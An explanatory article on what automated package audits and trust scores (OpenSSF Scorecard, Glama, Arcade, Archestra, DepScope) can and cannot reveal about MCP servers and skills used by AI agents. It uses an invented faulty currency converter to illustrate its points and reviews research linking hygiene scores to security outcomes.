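# What automated package audits reveal and hide about tools given to AI agents

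## What is an agent tool, and what can an audit of it look at?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model chooses the next step of a task, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many of those steps need an agent tool, a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a currency conversion. Third parties write many of these tools and publish them mostly as packages, which are bundles of code that anyone can download by name and version number.

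Public catalogues called registries list the packages, and some registries and independent services grade them automatically. An automated package audit inspects a published package and produces findings, a grade or a verdict. It relies mainly on hygiene signals, which are facts about the package's upkeep, such as its licence, the state of its dependencies (the other packages it needs to run) and the date of its latest code change. Popularity, the wording of the documentation and the absence of known dangerous code patterns often count too. Some audits combine the signals into one trust score, which a project can display on its page as a small image called a badge. A grade can be accurate about the package without showing whether the tool gives correct answers.

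### From the registry to the conversation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in late 2024. AI applications and outside tools both implement this shared protocol, so each application doesn't need custom code for every tool (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server, the host runs a component called a client that maintains the connection (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*).

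A developer who wants to publish a server can list it in the official MCP Registry, which was still in preview in July 2026. The registry stores no code. Each entry is a short file with the server's unique name, a description and a pointer to either a package on a public store, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or the network address of a running server. The publisher must first prove control of the GitHub account or web domain used in the server's name. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers leave security scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that copy the entries. Those marketplaces can also add their own ratings.

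The Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* is deliberately loose about removal. Maintainers take down illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function at all, but they allow servers that are buggy, low-quality or have security vulnerabilities. Users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The rule closest to a check on behaviour treats a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy and its code does something unrelated. A listing therefore shows only who published a server and where to find it.

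Once someone has connected a server to a host, the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives a list of the server's tools. Each tool has a name, an input schema that formally defines the arguments it accepts and their types, and usually a plain-language description. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification dated 28 July 2026, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its one required argument is a city name or zip code. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model, although a host with many servers may reveal them gradually instead.

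The model then picks a tool from the list based only on the text. According to Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, the name and schema determine how to call the tool, while the description covers when to use it, what it does and which side effects to expect. The model cannot inspect the code while it plans, and MCP has no built-in mechanism for checking that a description is accurate, complete and up to date.

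In ordinary software, a programmer who uses a library (a package of ready-made functions) writes explicit calls to it, so anyone can read in advance which functions the program uses and where. Majeed and colleagues point out that with MCP, the model decides which tools to call and when. A poor tool description can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool with no programmer there to notice, whereas a poor description of a library function mostly wastes a programmer's time.

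To use the tool, the client sends a second kind of request, `tools/call`, with the tool's name and the arguments that the model has filled in. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to read and continue from. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call and that the client validate results before the model sees them. If the tool has an output schema, the client can check the form of the result, for instance that the temperature is a number, but this check can't show whether the number is correct. The protocol also has an error flag, but the server sets it, so it covers only failures that the server's code detects.

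### Packages, servers and skills

How much an auditor can see depends on how the tool is delivered. In the simplest case, the user installs a package and the MCP server runs on the user's machine. The auditor can download the same files, read them and run them. Even then, the auditor may be unable to inspect part of the tool, because many local servers pass requests on to a web service whose code is private.

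A hosted MCP server runs on its operator's machines, and clients reach it over the network. Not all operators publish the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, counted 18,770 active servers in the official registry and found that 3,007 (16.0%) offered a remote address but neither a released package nor a link to source code. These servers have no package to audit, but an outsider can read their descriptions and, with any account or key the operator requires, send requests and examine the responses. A registry entry may also offer both a hosted address and an installable package, as the Model Context Protocol's *remote servers* documentation allows. An audit of that package covers the copy that users install, and it applies to the hosted copy only if the operator runs the same code.

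A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Anthropic developed the format and later released it as an open standard. The main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a description. According to the Agent Skills website, the agent loads only those two items at startup, reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens other files or runs bundled code as needed. Here too, the agent's first choice depends on a short text. But the full instructions then enter the model's context and direct what the agent does next, possibly with other tools, so an audit of the scripts alone misses much of what makes a skill work. The scripts also matter because the agent can run them without reading them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* advises users to audit any skill from a less-trusted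 source before use, starting with the contents of the bundled files.

### Reading the code and running it

A static scan inspects code and text without running them. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this type of scanner as one that "reasons about the code as written". The simplest scanners search for outdated functions. The most advanced can verify that code faithfully implements a communication protocol. Because a static scan does not depend on a particular run, it can find faults that appear only with rare inputs.

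In a dynamic test, the tester runs the tool on a set of inputs and observes what it does or returns. Black and colleagues note that this method raises few false alarms, if any. However, it covers only the inputs that the tester tried.

Both methods need something to compare the software against, such as a specification, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. Checking outputs requires a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. It could be a table of published answers, a second program known to be reliable or an expert's judgement.

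A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and its recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. If a set of packages contains 16 real problems and a scanner raises 10 alarms, 8 of them right, its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 50% (8 of 16). A scanner can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a scanner that raises an alarm for every package has perfect recall at the package level, but its alarms don't show which packages have problems.

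### Four questions about one tool

In an invented example, an MCP server offers a tool called `convert_currency` through a public package. The package has an open licence, current dependencies and recent commits (saved changes to its code). The tool is clearly described as converting an amount of money from one currency to another at the current exchange rate. The code looks up the rate but divides by it instead of multiplying. At 1 EUR = 1.25 USD, a request to convert 100 EUR to USD returns 100 / 1.25 = 80 USD instead of 100 × 1.25 = 125 USD. The tool reports no error, and 80 is valid under an output schema that requires a number, so the agent continues its task with the wrong amount.

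An audit could start by checking whether the package is well maintained. The evidence is in the licence file, the list of dependencies and the commit history. A static inspection can check these without running the package, so a machine can repeat it across a whole registry with little computation. `convert_currency` correctly scores well on this check because its developers do maintain the package.

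Static and dynamic inspection can both help determine whether a tool contains vulnerable or malicious code. A static scan can search for passwords left in the code, commands assembled from unchecked user input, and dependencies with published vulnerabilities. A dynamic test can run the tool in an isolated environment and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts, which may expose code that the package downloads only once it is running. An agent tool's description can also carry harmful instructions, because it is passed to the model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) points out that conventional security scanners analyze only source code and ignore tool descriptions. Neither kind of inspection would flag `convert_currency`, because dividing one number by another is not a security flaw.

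It is harder for a machine to determine whether the tool does what its description says, because this requires comparing ordinary language with code. A person or a language model can do this statically by reading the two side by side, and a dynamic test can add evidence about effects that the description leaves out. A mismatch between the description and the code is called a description-code inconsistency. The tool's answer can still be correct despite a mismatch. For example, a converter that correctly returned 125 USD might also send every amount to an advertiser.

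`convert_currency` is a difficult case for this comparison. Its code looks up a rate, returns an amount in the target currency and does nothing else, so a reviewer who checks only whether the text and code concern the same task will find that they match. A reviewer who follows the arithmetic may catch the error, but only if they know which way the rate is quoted. Division would be correct if the rate were 0.80 euros per dollar instead of 1.25 dollars per euro.

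The natural way to check whether a tool's outputs are correct is a dynamic test with an oracle. A single call exposes the fault in `convert_currency` if the tester knows the rate and picks a suitable case; a conversion from euros to euros would pass because the rate is 1. Static analysis can in principle prove that code meets a precise specification, but a one-sentence description is rarely precise enough, and a proof about the code would not show that the exchange rate was a week out of date. Oracles are also harder to find for some tools than for others. A currency converter is easy to check against published rates, within a small tolerance for rounding and timing, whereas a web search has no single correct list of results.

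## How do audits turn signals into a trust score?

An audit scores each signal, weights those scores, and adds or averages them to produce a trust score. To know what the trust score means, a reader needs both the list of signals and their weights.

### The checks in OpenSSF Scorecard

Scorecard is an open-source program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which publishes both the checks and their weights. The program inspects a project's repository, where developers keep the source code and its history (usually on GitHub), not the published package. If a user enters the name of an npm or PyPI package, Scorecard uses the name only to find the matching repository. OpenSSF runs Scorecard weekly on the million open-source projects it considers most critical.

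Scorecard has 18 default checks and one experimental check, Webhooks. Each check returns a score from 0 to 10 and has a risk label that determines how much the score counts toward the total.

| Check | What earns a good score | Risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | No unsafe patterns in the project's GitHub automation scripts | Critical | 10 |
| Binary-Artifacts | No compiled programs among the source files | High | 7.5 |
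| Branch-Protection | Rules that restrict changes to the main and release versions of the code | High | 7.5 |
| Code-Review | A second person approves changes before they go in | High | 7.5 |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | A tool that helps keep dependencies current | High | 7.5 |
| Maintained | A project at least 90 days old with recent activity | High | 7.5 |
| Signed-Releases | Cryptographic signatures on releases | High | 7.5 |
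| Token-Permissions | Read-only access for automation scripts | High | 7.5 |
| Vulnerabilities | No known vulnerabilities left unfixed | High | 7.5 |
| Fuzzing | Tests that feed the program random or unexpected input | Medium | 5 |
| Packaging | Automated publishing of official packages | Medium | 5 |
| Pinned-Dependencies | Dependencies fixed to exact versions | Medium | 5 |
| SAST | Use of a static code analysis tool | Medium | 5 |
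| Security-Policy | A published security policy | Medium | 5 |
| CI-Tests | Automated tests that run before changes go in | Low | 2.5 |
| CII-Best-Practices | An OpenSSF Best Practices badge | Low | 2.5 |
| Contributors | Contributors from at least two organisations | Low | 2.5 |
| License | A declared licence | Low | 2.5 |

Most of these checks look for signs of good practice in a repository. In OpenSSF's documentation from May 2024, the License check gives 6 points for a file with a name such as LICENSE, 3 for keeping it in the top-level folder and 1 for a recognised open-source licence. The Maintained check gives full marks for at least one commit a week over the previous 90 days, and zero if the developers have archived the project. OpenSSF acknowledges that some software needs no maintenance, such as a small library that determines whether a number is even.

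Code-Review covers roughly the last 30 commits. It deducts 7 points if one change by a human was committed without review and another 3 if several were. The check counts approvals but cannot measure how careful the reviews were. OpenSSF warns that a reviewer may miss a fault, or may be the author using a second account.

CI-Tests comes closest to checking correctness, but it has one of the lowest weights. It searches the records of recent commits for the names of known testing services, or for names containing the word "test", and does not examine the tests themselves. The developers of `convert_currency`, the invented tool that divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, could have written a test confirming that 100 EUR becomes 80 USD, and the project would still get full marks for running it.

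### A worked score

The total is a weighted average. Each check's score is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of these products is divided by the sum of the weights. For simplicity, suppose only five checks return a result for `convert_currency`. Dangerous-Workflow, Maintained, Security-Policy and License each score 10. Code-Review scores 0 because the only developer approves their own changes.

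(10 × 10 + 7.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 0 + 5 × 10 + 2.5 × 10) / (10 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 5 + 2.5) = 250 / 32.5 = 7.7

If the developer corrected the division, the tool would return 125 USD instead of 80, but the score would stay the same because none of its five inputs would change. If a colleague instead approved the recent changes without noticing the fault, the score would rise to 10.

A check can also return −1, which means Scorecard found too little evidence to decide. OpenSSF (2026) gave a young project called setec a score of 5.4 on 20 April 2026. Nine checks returned 10, eight returned 0, and Signed-Releases returned −1 because the project had not released anything. The published weights produce 5.4 only if the average excludes the inconclusive check (525 / 97.5 = 5.4). Counting it as zero would give 5.0 (525 / 105). Excluding it is fair to a project that has nothing to sign, but the total doesn't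 show that one check is missing.

The total also depends on the version of the scan. OpenSSF leaves CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool out of its weekly scan because they take a lot of resources to run at scale. Without those three checks, setec would score 425 / 85 = 5.0 on the same facts.

The individual scores for setec also need interpretation. It got 0 for Maintained only because its repository was less than 90 days old, but an abandoned project can get 0 too. One automation file earned setec 10 for Packaging because it publishes the project's packages. The same file helped lower Token-Permissions to 0 because it gives all its jobs permission to write packages.

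### Scores made for agent tools

Scorecard treats an MCP server like any other software project. Some catalogues of MCP servers calculate their own scores for the servers they list, which also cover things an agent depends on, such as each tool's description and input schema.

Glama, a registry of MCP servers, collects evidence from running code. It builds each open-source server, starts it in an isolated virtual machine, and requests its list of tools. It also records the server's network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file). Warning signs include reading login keys the server doesn't need, contacting an address that appears nowhere in its code, and writing files outside its own folder. If a finding looks malicious, Glama reviews the server and may remove it. Findings that only look risky appear on the server's page. For hosted servers, Glama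 connects with test credentials and searches the traffic, including the responses, for similar patterns.

This is a dynamic safety test. None of the steps Glama describes checks whether a tool's answer is correct, so they would not flag `convert_currency`.

Glama grades the tool definitions separately. It rates each tool from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: clarity of purpose, guidance on when to use the tool, disclosure of side effects, explanation of parameters, conciseness, and completeness. It also rates the server's coherence, which means whether its tools overlap or leave gaps and whether they fit its stated purpose. A server described as a database client that lets the agent run any command on the machine would score poorly on coherence. Definition quality makes up 70% of the overall quality score and coherence the other 30%, so the sandbox findings don't affect it.

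Arcade, a company that builds tools for agents, also gives definitions a large share of the grade, but only for servers with public source code. For these servers, Arcade's *How We Score Every MCP Server* gives definition quality (the tool's name, description and input schema) a weight of 50%, protocol compliance 20% and "supportability" 30%. It grades hosted servers without public code 40% on protocol compliance, 30% on the security of logins and connections, and 30% on supportability. Their definitions don't count, although a connected client can read them. An A for a hosted server is therefore based on different evidence from an A for a server with public code.

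Chi, in *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works*, describes a score that gives most weight to protocol features. Archestra's catalogue lists close to 900 servers and awards each up to 100 points: 40 for protocol features and 20 each for GitHub activity, documentation and code quality. A server gets 8 points for offering tools and 8 for offering resources, which are data that an agent can read. It gets 5 for prompt templates and 5 for being able to request text from the host's model. Each of two connection methods adds 4, and there are smaller amounts for three other features. (The listed items add up to 42, slightly more than the stated maximum of 40.)

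A server that offers only `convert_currency`, over a local connection, would get 12 of the 40 points. A currency converter doesn't need most of the missing features, such as prompt templates. Arcade treats a server that offers only tools as fully compliant and gives no credit for optional extras. But it limits servers that work only over a local connection to half marks for protocol compliance, because hosted clients cannot reach them.

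That limit can affect the score more than whether the tool's answers are correct. Suppose Arcade gives the converter 90 for definition quality, 50 for protocol compliance and 80 for supportability. The total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 79, a B. Correcting the division would not raise this total, but adding a web connection could raise protocol compliance to 100 and the total to 89, an A.

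Both scores also reward popularity and signs of organisational support. Arcade's supportability measure for public code includes GitHub stars (users' bookmarks of a project), the licence, the date of the latest change, the number of contributors and whether an organisation owns the project. For hosted servers, it covers service guarantees and compliance certificates instead. Archestra gives up to 10 points for stars, with none for projects that have fewer than 10 stars and all 10 for those with more than 1,000. It also gives up to 6 points for contributors, but none to a project with a single author. Chi limits GitHub activity to 20 points partly because the figures are easy to manipulate.

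Archestra's other measures don't assess the tool's output either. Documentation points depend mainly on the README, a project's introductory file, with a small part for linking back to Archestra's catalogue or badge. Code quality covers the number and familiarity of the dependencies, automated build and test systems, and published releases. Chi acknowledges that code quality is hard to measure without running the code. Neither Archestra nor Arcade describes calling a tool and checking its answer.

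### The study behind definition grades

Glama based its definition score on research. In *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)*, a post on Glama's website, punkpeye cites two studies from February 2026, one on how common poor descriptions are and the other on how descriptions affect an agent's choice of tool.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools from 103 servers. They used Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, including tutorials, Reddit discussions and research articles, to decide what a tool description should contain. They settled on six components: the tool's purpose, guidelines for using it, its limitations, an explanation of its parameters, examples, and enough length and detail, usually at least three or four sentences.

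Three language models from different developers then scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. Hasan and colleagues counted an average below 3 as a defect, or "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor design. For example, the stated purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search` scored 3, 2 and 3, so its average of 2.7 counted as a defect. The researchers collected the descriptions by sending `tools/list` requests to the servers, so the models graded the text without seeing the code behind it.

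Of the tool descriptions, 97.1% had at least one defect. About 90% did not adequately state the tool's limitations, 89% lacked proper usage guidelines, and 56% did not explain the tool's purpose clearly enough. Servers maintained by companies such as PayPal and GitHub did no better than those from the wider community. PayPal's entire description of its `create_invoice` tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

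The 97.1% figure counts every tool with at least one weak component, which is a demanding standard. Judged on purpose alone, 44% of the tools passed. Some of the defects may also be harmless. Missing or poor examples counted as a defect in 78% of the tools, but when Hasan and colleagues later removed the examples from improved descriptions, agents did not succeed significantly less often.

To find out whether better descriptions help, the researchers had a language model rewrite them and tested agents with both versions on MCP-Universe, a set of 231 automatically checked tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. The rewritten descriptions raised the median success rate by 5.85 percentage points. They also increased the median number of steps by 67%, which makes agents slower and more expensive to run.

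For three of the four models, the "before" figures came from another team's published results, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. The comparison is cleaner for the fourth model, Qwen3-Next-80B, because Hasan and colleagues ran both versions themselves. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%.

The rewritten descriptions had median scores between 4.7 and 5 on every component, but agents did worse with them in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full descriptions and 67.5% with a shorter version that contained only the purpose and guidelines. The researchers attributed part of this difference to vague or contradictory statements that the rewriting model had added under "limitations". A high grade for a tool's definition is therefore modest evidence that an agent will use the tool well, because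 a longer description can get a high grade and still make the agent's work harder.

### How wording changes an agent's choice

In the other study, *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how a model chooses among tools that can do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions, such as managing files. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet their own quality standard and left the other four unchanged. They then gave 1,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, which had to pick one of the five servers each time. Random identifiers prevented it from relying on the tools' names.

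The model picked the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. It was 78% when the request was vague, such as "Read file," and 68% when the request was detailed.

Glama cites this result as showing that models select well-described tools 260% more often than poorly documented ones. The 260% is the increase from 20%, the rate expected from random choice, to 72%, so it doesn't compare the rewritten server with the other four servers. Those four shared the remaining 28%, or 7% each on average, so the model picked the rewritten server about ten times as often as a typical competitor.

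The 20% baseline is weak because Wang and colleagues did not report how often the model picked the same servers before the rewriting. If the model already favoured some of them, the new wording accounts for less of the result. They also tested only one model, and newer ones may choose differently.

Other research also suggests that wording matters. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that certain edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it when alternatives are available. Clear definitions also help once the model has picked a tool. In Arcade's *Why Your MCP Tools Fail*, all 14 models tested failed with vague input schemas and passed with descriptive ones, although Arcade has a commercial interest in well-designed tools.

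### Why a clear description need not be true

Wang and colleagues also tested four qualities of a description, including accuracy, by generating descriptions for servers with identical code and varying one quality at a time. The model selected a server 15.9% of the time when its description did well on accuracy and 7.1% when it did poorly. But the model could not see the code, so it could only respond to the wording, such as more precise statements about the parameters and the tool's limits. An equally precise but false description would presumably have raised the selection rate too, though the experiment did not include one.

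The same problem affects any grade based on text alone. The developers of `convert_currency` could write that the tool converts a positive amount at the current exchange rate, does not support historical rates, and returns an amount in the target currency. They could also explain each parameter and when to use the tool. A grader with only this text would have good reason to award full marks, because the text doesn't reveal that the code divides where it should multiply.

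An example of the tool's output would not necessarily help. If the developers copied a real result into the description, it would show 100 EUR converting to 80 USD, which is what the code returns but is wrong.

When Hasan and colleagues rewrote tool descriptions, they judged that a language model could not reliably add realistic examples or a full list of limitations without seeing the tools in use, because it might invent them. So they ran each tool on at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail or return nothing. A stock-price tool, for instance, returned an empty result when asked for Salesforce's price on a single day, because it needs a start date and a different end date. These runs improved the rewritten descriptions, but the grading still used only the text.

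### What one number loses

A weighted average lets high scores on some checks offset low scores on others, even when the checks are unrelated. Suppose a project scores 0 on Dangerous-Workflow, the only default Scorecard check labeled critical, and 10 on the other 17. Its total is 950 / 105 = 9.0, even though the unsafe patterns this check looks for can let an outsider take over the repository.

Different problems can also produce the same total. The 7.7 for `convert_currency` came from an active project without code review. If Code-Review had scored 10 and Maintained 0, the total would still have been 7.7, because the two checks have equal weight. But a user would need to have someone review the code in the first case and find out whether anyone still fixes faults in the second. OpenSSF warns that the aggregate score does not show what a project is or isn't doing, and adds that scores change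 as the developers add or refine checks.

Turning a score into a verdict takes further judgement. DepScope, a service that grades packages for use by AI agents, gave a health score of 50 out of 100 to two packages that scan MCP servers for security problems. DepScope's *mcp-security-audit* page, in a copy from April 2026, shows the label "safe to use", while its *mcp-security-scanner* (2026) page, in a copy from August, shows "use with caution".

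The breakdown is identical too: 20 of 25 points for maintenance, 0 of 20 for popularity, 25 of 25 for security, 3 of 15 for maturity and 2 of 15 for community. DepScope may have changed its thresholds between April and August, or its labels may depend on something the breakdown doesn't show. Either way, an agent that read only the label could install one package and hesitate over the other on the same evidence. The August page also labels a score of 50 "low" in one line and "moderate" in another.

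The breakdown is more informative than either label. Each package lost 50 points, 45 of them for popularity, maturity and community. Both pages report no known vulnerabilities, so the middling scores mostly reflect how few people use the packages so far.

The people behind these scores recommend not relying on the total alone. Chi calls Archestra's score a filter for deciding which servers deserve a closer look. He suggests skipping servers that score below 40 for now, but advises an independent review even for one that scores 95. Scorecard can also report individual findings in a structured form, so a user who only needs to know whether a project is archived can check that and ignore the average.

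## Does a good hygiene score go with fewer security problems?

OpenSSF created Scorecard partly to help people judge whether the open-source software they depend on is safe. Its checks are rules of thumb, so they help with this only if projects with good scores have fewer security problems. Researchers at North Carolina State University tested this in 2022 and again, with far more data, in 2025. The first study found more reported vulnerabilities in projects with higher scores, and the second found fewer.

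### The 2022 study

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) started with Scorecard results for about 959,000 npm and PyPI packages. They searched two public databases, OSV and Snyk, for vulnerabilities in those packages. They found vulnerabilities in only 2,422 packages, about 1 in 400, and limited their analysis to these.

Contrary to expectation, packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities, with each additional point going with 0.5 more. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, as the score explained only 4% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities.

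The individual checks did little better. The best of four statistical models explained 12% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities, and the worst was less accurate than predicting the average for every package. Zahan and colleagues named Maintained, Code-Review, Branch-Protection and Security-Policy as the most important practices and recommended them for reducing vulnerabilities. But they ranked the checks by how much each helped predict the number of vulnerabilities, not by whether the practice lowered it.

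The unexpected result may be because people look harder for flaws in widely used software. On average, the packages in the sample had 72 million downloads a year and 427 other packages that depended directly on them. Popular projects may adopt more security practices and also attract more researchers and attackers, who find more flaws. The 2022 study did not control for popularity, so it could not separate these effects.

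The study also could not show whether good practices help a package avoid reported vulnerabilities altogether, because every package in its sample had at least one.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, identified two further weaknesses in the 2022 study. Scorecard grades repositories, but the study counted vulnerabilities for each package, so packages in the same repository had the same score even if their vulnerability counts differed. The study also left out vulnerabilities in a package's dependencies.

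The scores also described each project at one moment, while the vulnerability counts covered its whole history. A project that introduced code review after a series of serious flaws would have a good score and a high count, even if the reviews had prevented new flaws.

### Comparing similar projects

For the second study, the researchers began with 2.1 million npm packages. They kept those with a GitHub repository, at least one dependency and at least one other package that depended on them, then removed every repository that held more than one package. This left about 146,000 packages with Scorecard results, including many with no known vulnerabilities.

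The study measured three outcomes:

- the number of publicly known, unfixed vulnerabilities in the package and its dependencies
- the average time the package kept using a vulnerable version of a dependency after a fixed version was available (repair time)
- the average time it kept using any outdated version of a dependency (update time)

Repair time therefore measures how quickly developers adopt other people's security fixes, not how quickly they fix their own code. The researchers could calculate it for only about 22,000 packages, because the others had either no known vulnerabilities in their dependencies or vulnerabilities that remained unpatched.

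Zahan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, presents a revised version of the analysis that controls for each project's age, size, number of contributors, downloads, direct dependencies and time since the last commit. Zahan first used a regression to estimate how each outcome changed with the total score, with these characteristics held constant.

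Zahan then used propensity score matching, which tries to imitate an experiment using data from ordinary projects. A statistical model used each project's six characteristics to estimate its chance of having a high score. Zahan paired high-scoring projects with low-scoring ones that had nearly the same estimated chance, and compared their outcomes. The pairing is meant to avoid comparing a large, popular, high-scoring project with a small, obscure, low-scoring one.

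| Outcome | Regression: change per extra point | Matching: high scorers compared with low scorers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | 18% fewer | 5.2 fewer | 4.7 to 5.7 fewer |
| Repair time | 5% shorter | 216.8 days shorter | 193.2 to 241.8 days shorter |
| Update time | 3% longer | 52.3 days shorter | 44.8 to 60.2 days shorter |

A "high" score here meant only 3 or more out of 10, which was enough to put a project in the top quarter. The median was 2, so the comparison is mostly between projects with few of the practices and projects with almost none. It provides little evidence about whether a project that scores 9 is safer than one that scores 7.

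The average difference of 5.2 vulnerabilities is also larger than the total number in a typical package. In the nearly identical dataset that Zahan and Williams used, the median was 1 known vulnerability and the mean was 16.4. A minority of packages with very many vulnerabilities must account for much of the average difference.

### The uncertain result for repair time

In the earlier version of the analysis, Zahan and Williams also found that higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities and faster updates, but they reached a different conclusion about repair time. Their regression suggested that projects with higher scores adopted security fixes sooner, but after matching, those projects took about 75 days longer. They concluded that characteristics of the projects probably influenced the result.

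The two versions used almost the same packages but analysed them differently. The earlier one split projects at the median score, while the dissertation compared the top quarter with the rest. Zahan also controlled for the time since the last commit and used another method to calculate the difference between the matched groups. Any of these changes could have turned a 75-day delay into a 217-day improvement.

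The results for older projects changed direction too. In the earlier analysis, older projects with higher scores were slower to adopt security fixes, but in the dissertation they were about 430 days faster, the largest improvement of any subgroup. The narrow confidence interval in the table reflects only random variation in the data, not how much the result depends on the method. The effect on repair time is best treated as unsettled.

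The average for update time also hides large differences between kinds of projects. Among projects with many contributors, high scorers updated their dependencies 87 days sooner than low scorers. Among the smallest projects, high scorers updated 146 days later, and the delay was about the same among projects with few downloads. For a small agent tool with few users, a higher score may therefore be a poor sign that the developers keep its dependencies current.

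Even the more consistent results don't prove that the practices caused the improvement. Matching can balance the six characteristics that Zahan measured, but not others, such as whether a company pays people to maintain the project. The data also come from a single moment, so they can't show whether a project adopted the practices before its security improved.

### Vulnerabilities on both sides of the comparison

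Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check gives 10 points to a project with no known unfixed vulnerabilities and 0 to a project with ten or more. If the overall score includes this check, having fewer vulnerabilities automatically raises the score, so the two will be related even if none of the other practices makes any difference.

In both studies, the researchers removed the check when they tested practices individually. But Zahan used Scorecard's total score for the main comparison and does not describe recalculating it without the check.

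The effect could be large because most npm projects score so low. Consider a project that gets the most common result on each of the 15 checks in OpenSSF's weekly scan, apart from Vulnerabilities. It gets 10 for having no compiled programs among its source files and 10 for its licence. It gets 0 on seven checks, including Code-Review and Maintained. Five others are inconclusive and don't count. If the project has ten or more known vulnerabilities, its total is:

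(7.5 × 10 + 2.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 0) / 57.5 = 1.7

With no known vulnerabilities, the total is:

(7.5 × 10 + 2.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 10) / 57.5 = 3.0

The first project would be in Zahan's low-scoring group and the second in the high-scoring group, although their practices are identical. Part of the 5.2 difference may therefore come from how Scorecard calculates the total.

Old data may have weakened this effect. Zahan reran Scorecard on repositories that had full marks for Vulnerabilities in the public dataset, and several had known vulnerabilities. A cleaner test would remove the Vulnerabilities check from the total score and repeat the matching.

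### The practices that mattered

Zahan also examined which practices best predicted the outcomes. The models included the six project characteristics and explained 39% of the variation in known vulnerabilities, 50% in repair time and 32% in update time. Contributors, Code-Review, License, CI-Tests and Pinned-Dependencies were among the most useful checks for predicting all three.

The direction of the relationship varied by check. Projects that did well on Contributors, License or Pinned-Dependencies had better outcomes than matched projects that did poorly. Projects that did well on Code-Review had more known vulnerabilities, longer repair times and longer update times. Projects that did well on Branch-Protection or Dependency-Update-Tool also had more vulnerabilities. Results for CI-Tests were mixed, but projects that ran automated tests on most proposed changes did better on all three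 outcomes.

These results fit poorly with Scorecard's weights. Code-Review counts three times as much as License, yet it was associated with worse outcomes, while License was associated with better ones. Zahan notes that the License check has no inherent link to security. Having a licence file may simply be a sign that developers look after their project in other ways.

Zahan suggests that projects with code review have more known vulnerabilities because reviewers find more of them. This is plausible for flaws in a project's own code, but the count also includes flaws that other people reported in its dependencies. Better detection also doesn't explain the slower updates. A simpler explanation is that each update must wait for a second person's approval.

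Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source dependencies, reached the opposite conclusion about code review. In its 2022 research, it modeled about 12,800 Java projects and found that Code-Review was the practice most closely associated with good security outcomes. Differences in programming language, security measure and statistical method could all contribute to the disagreement.

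The check is also a crude measure of review, and it doesn't count reviews by automated tools. In Sonatype's 2023 data, only about 19% of projects scored above zero and 2% got full marks. Other checks have similar gaps. For example, according to Zahan, SAST recognises only a few static analysis tools, so a project that uses a different one can get 0.

The ranking also depends on which checks the researchers include. Zahan and Williams had no data for Contributors or CI-Tests, and Maintained was among their most important practices for all three outcomes. The dissertation included both checks, and Maintained dropped out of the leading group. The evidence is too unstable to justify choosing a tool because it passes one particular check.

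### What the outcomes leave out

All three outcomes concern publicly known flaws or delays in updating dependencies. Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it, and there may be obscure packages that nobody has checked for flaws. Only 49% of packages in the dissertation's dataset were linked to any public vulnerability data. A count of zero known vulnerabilities can therefore mean that a package is secure or nobody has examined it.

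None of the three outcomes measures whether a package computes the right answer. Even with its faulty division, `convert_currency` would count as a success on all three if it had no known vulnerabilities and its developers installed every update on the day it appeared.

These studies did not test whether tools with high hygiene scores give more accurate output, so their results can't support that claim. Well-maintained tools may give more correct answers, because active developers can respond when users report a wrong result and automated tests can catch some errors before release.

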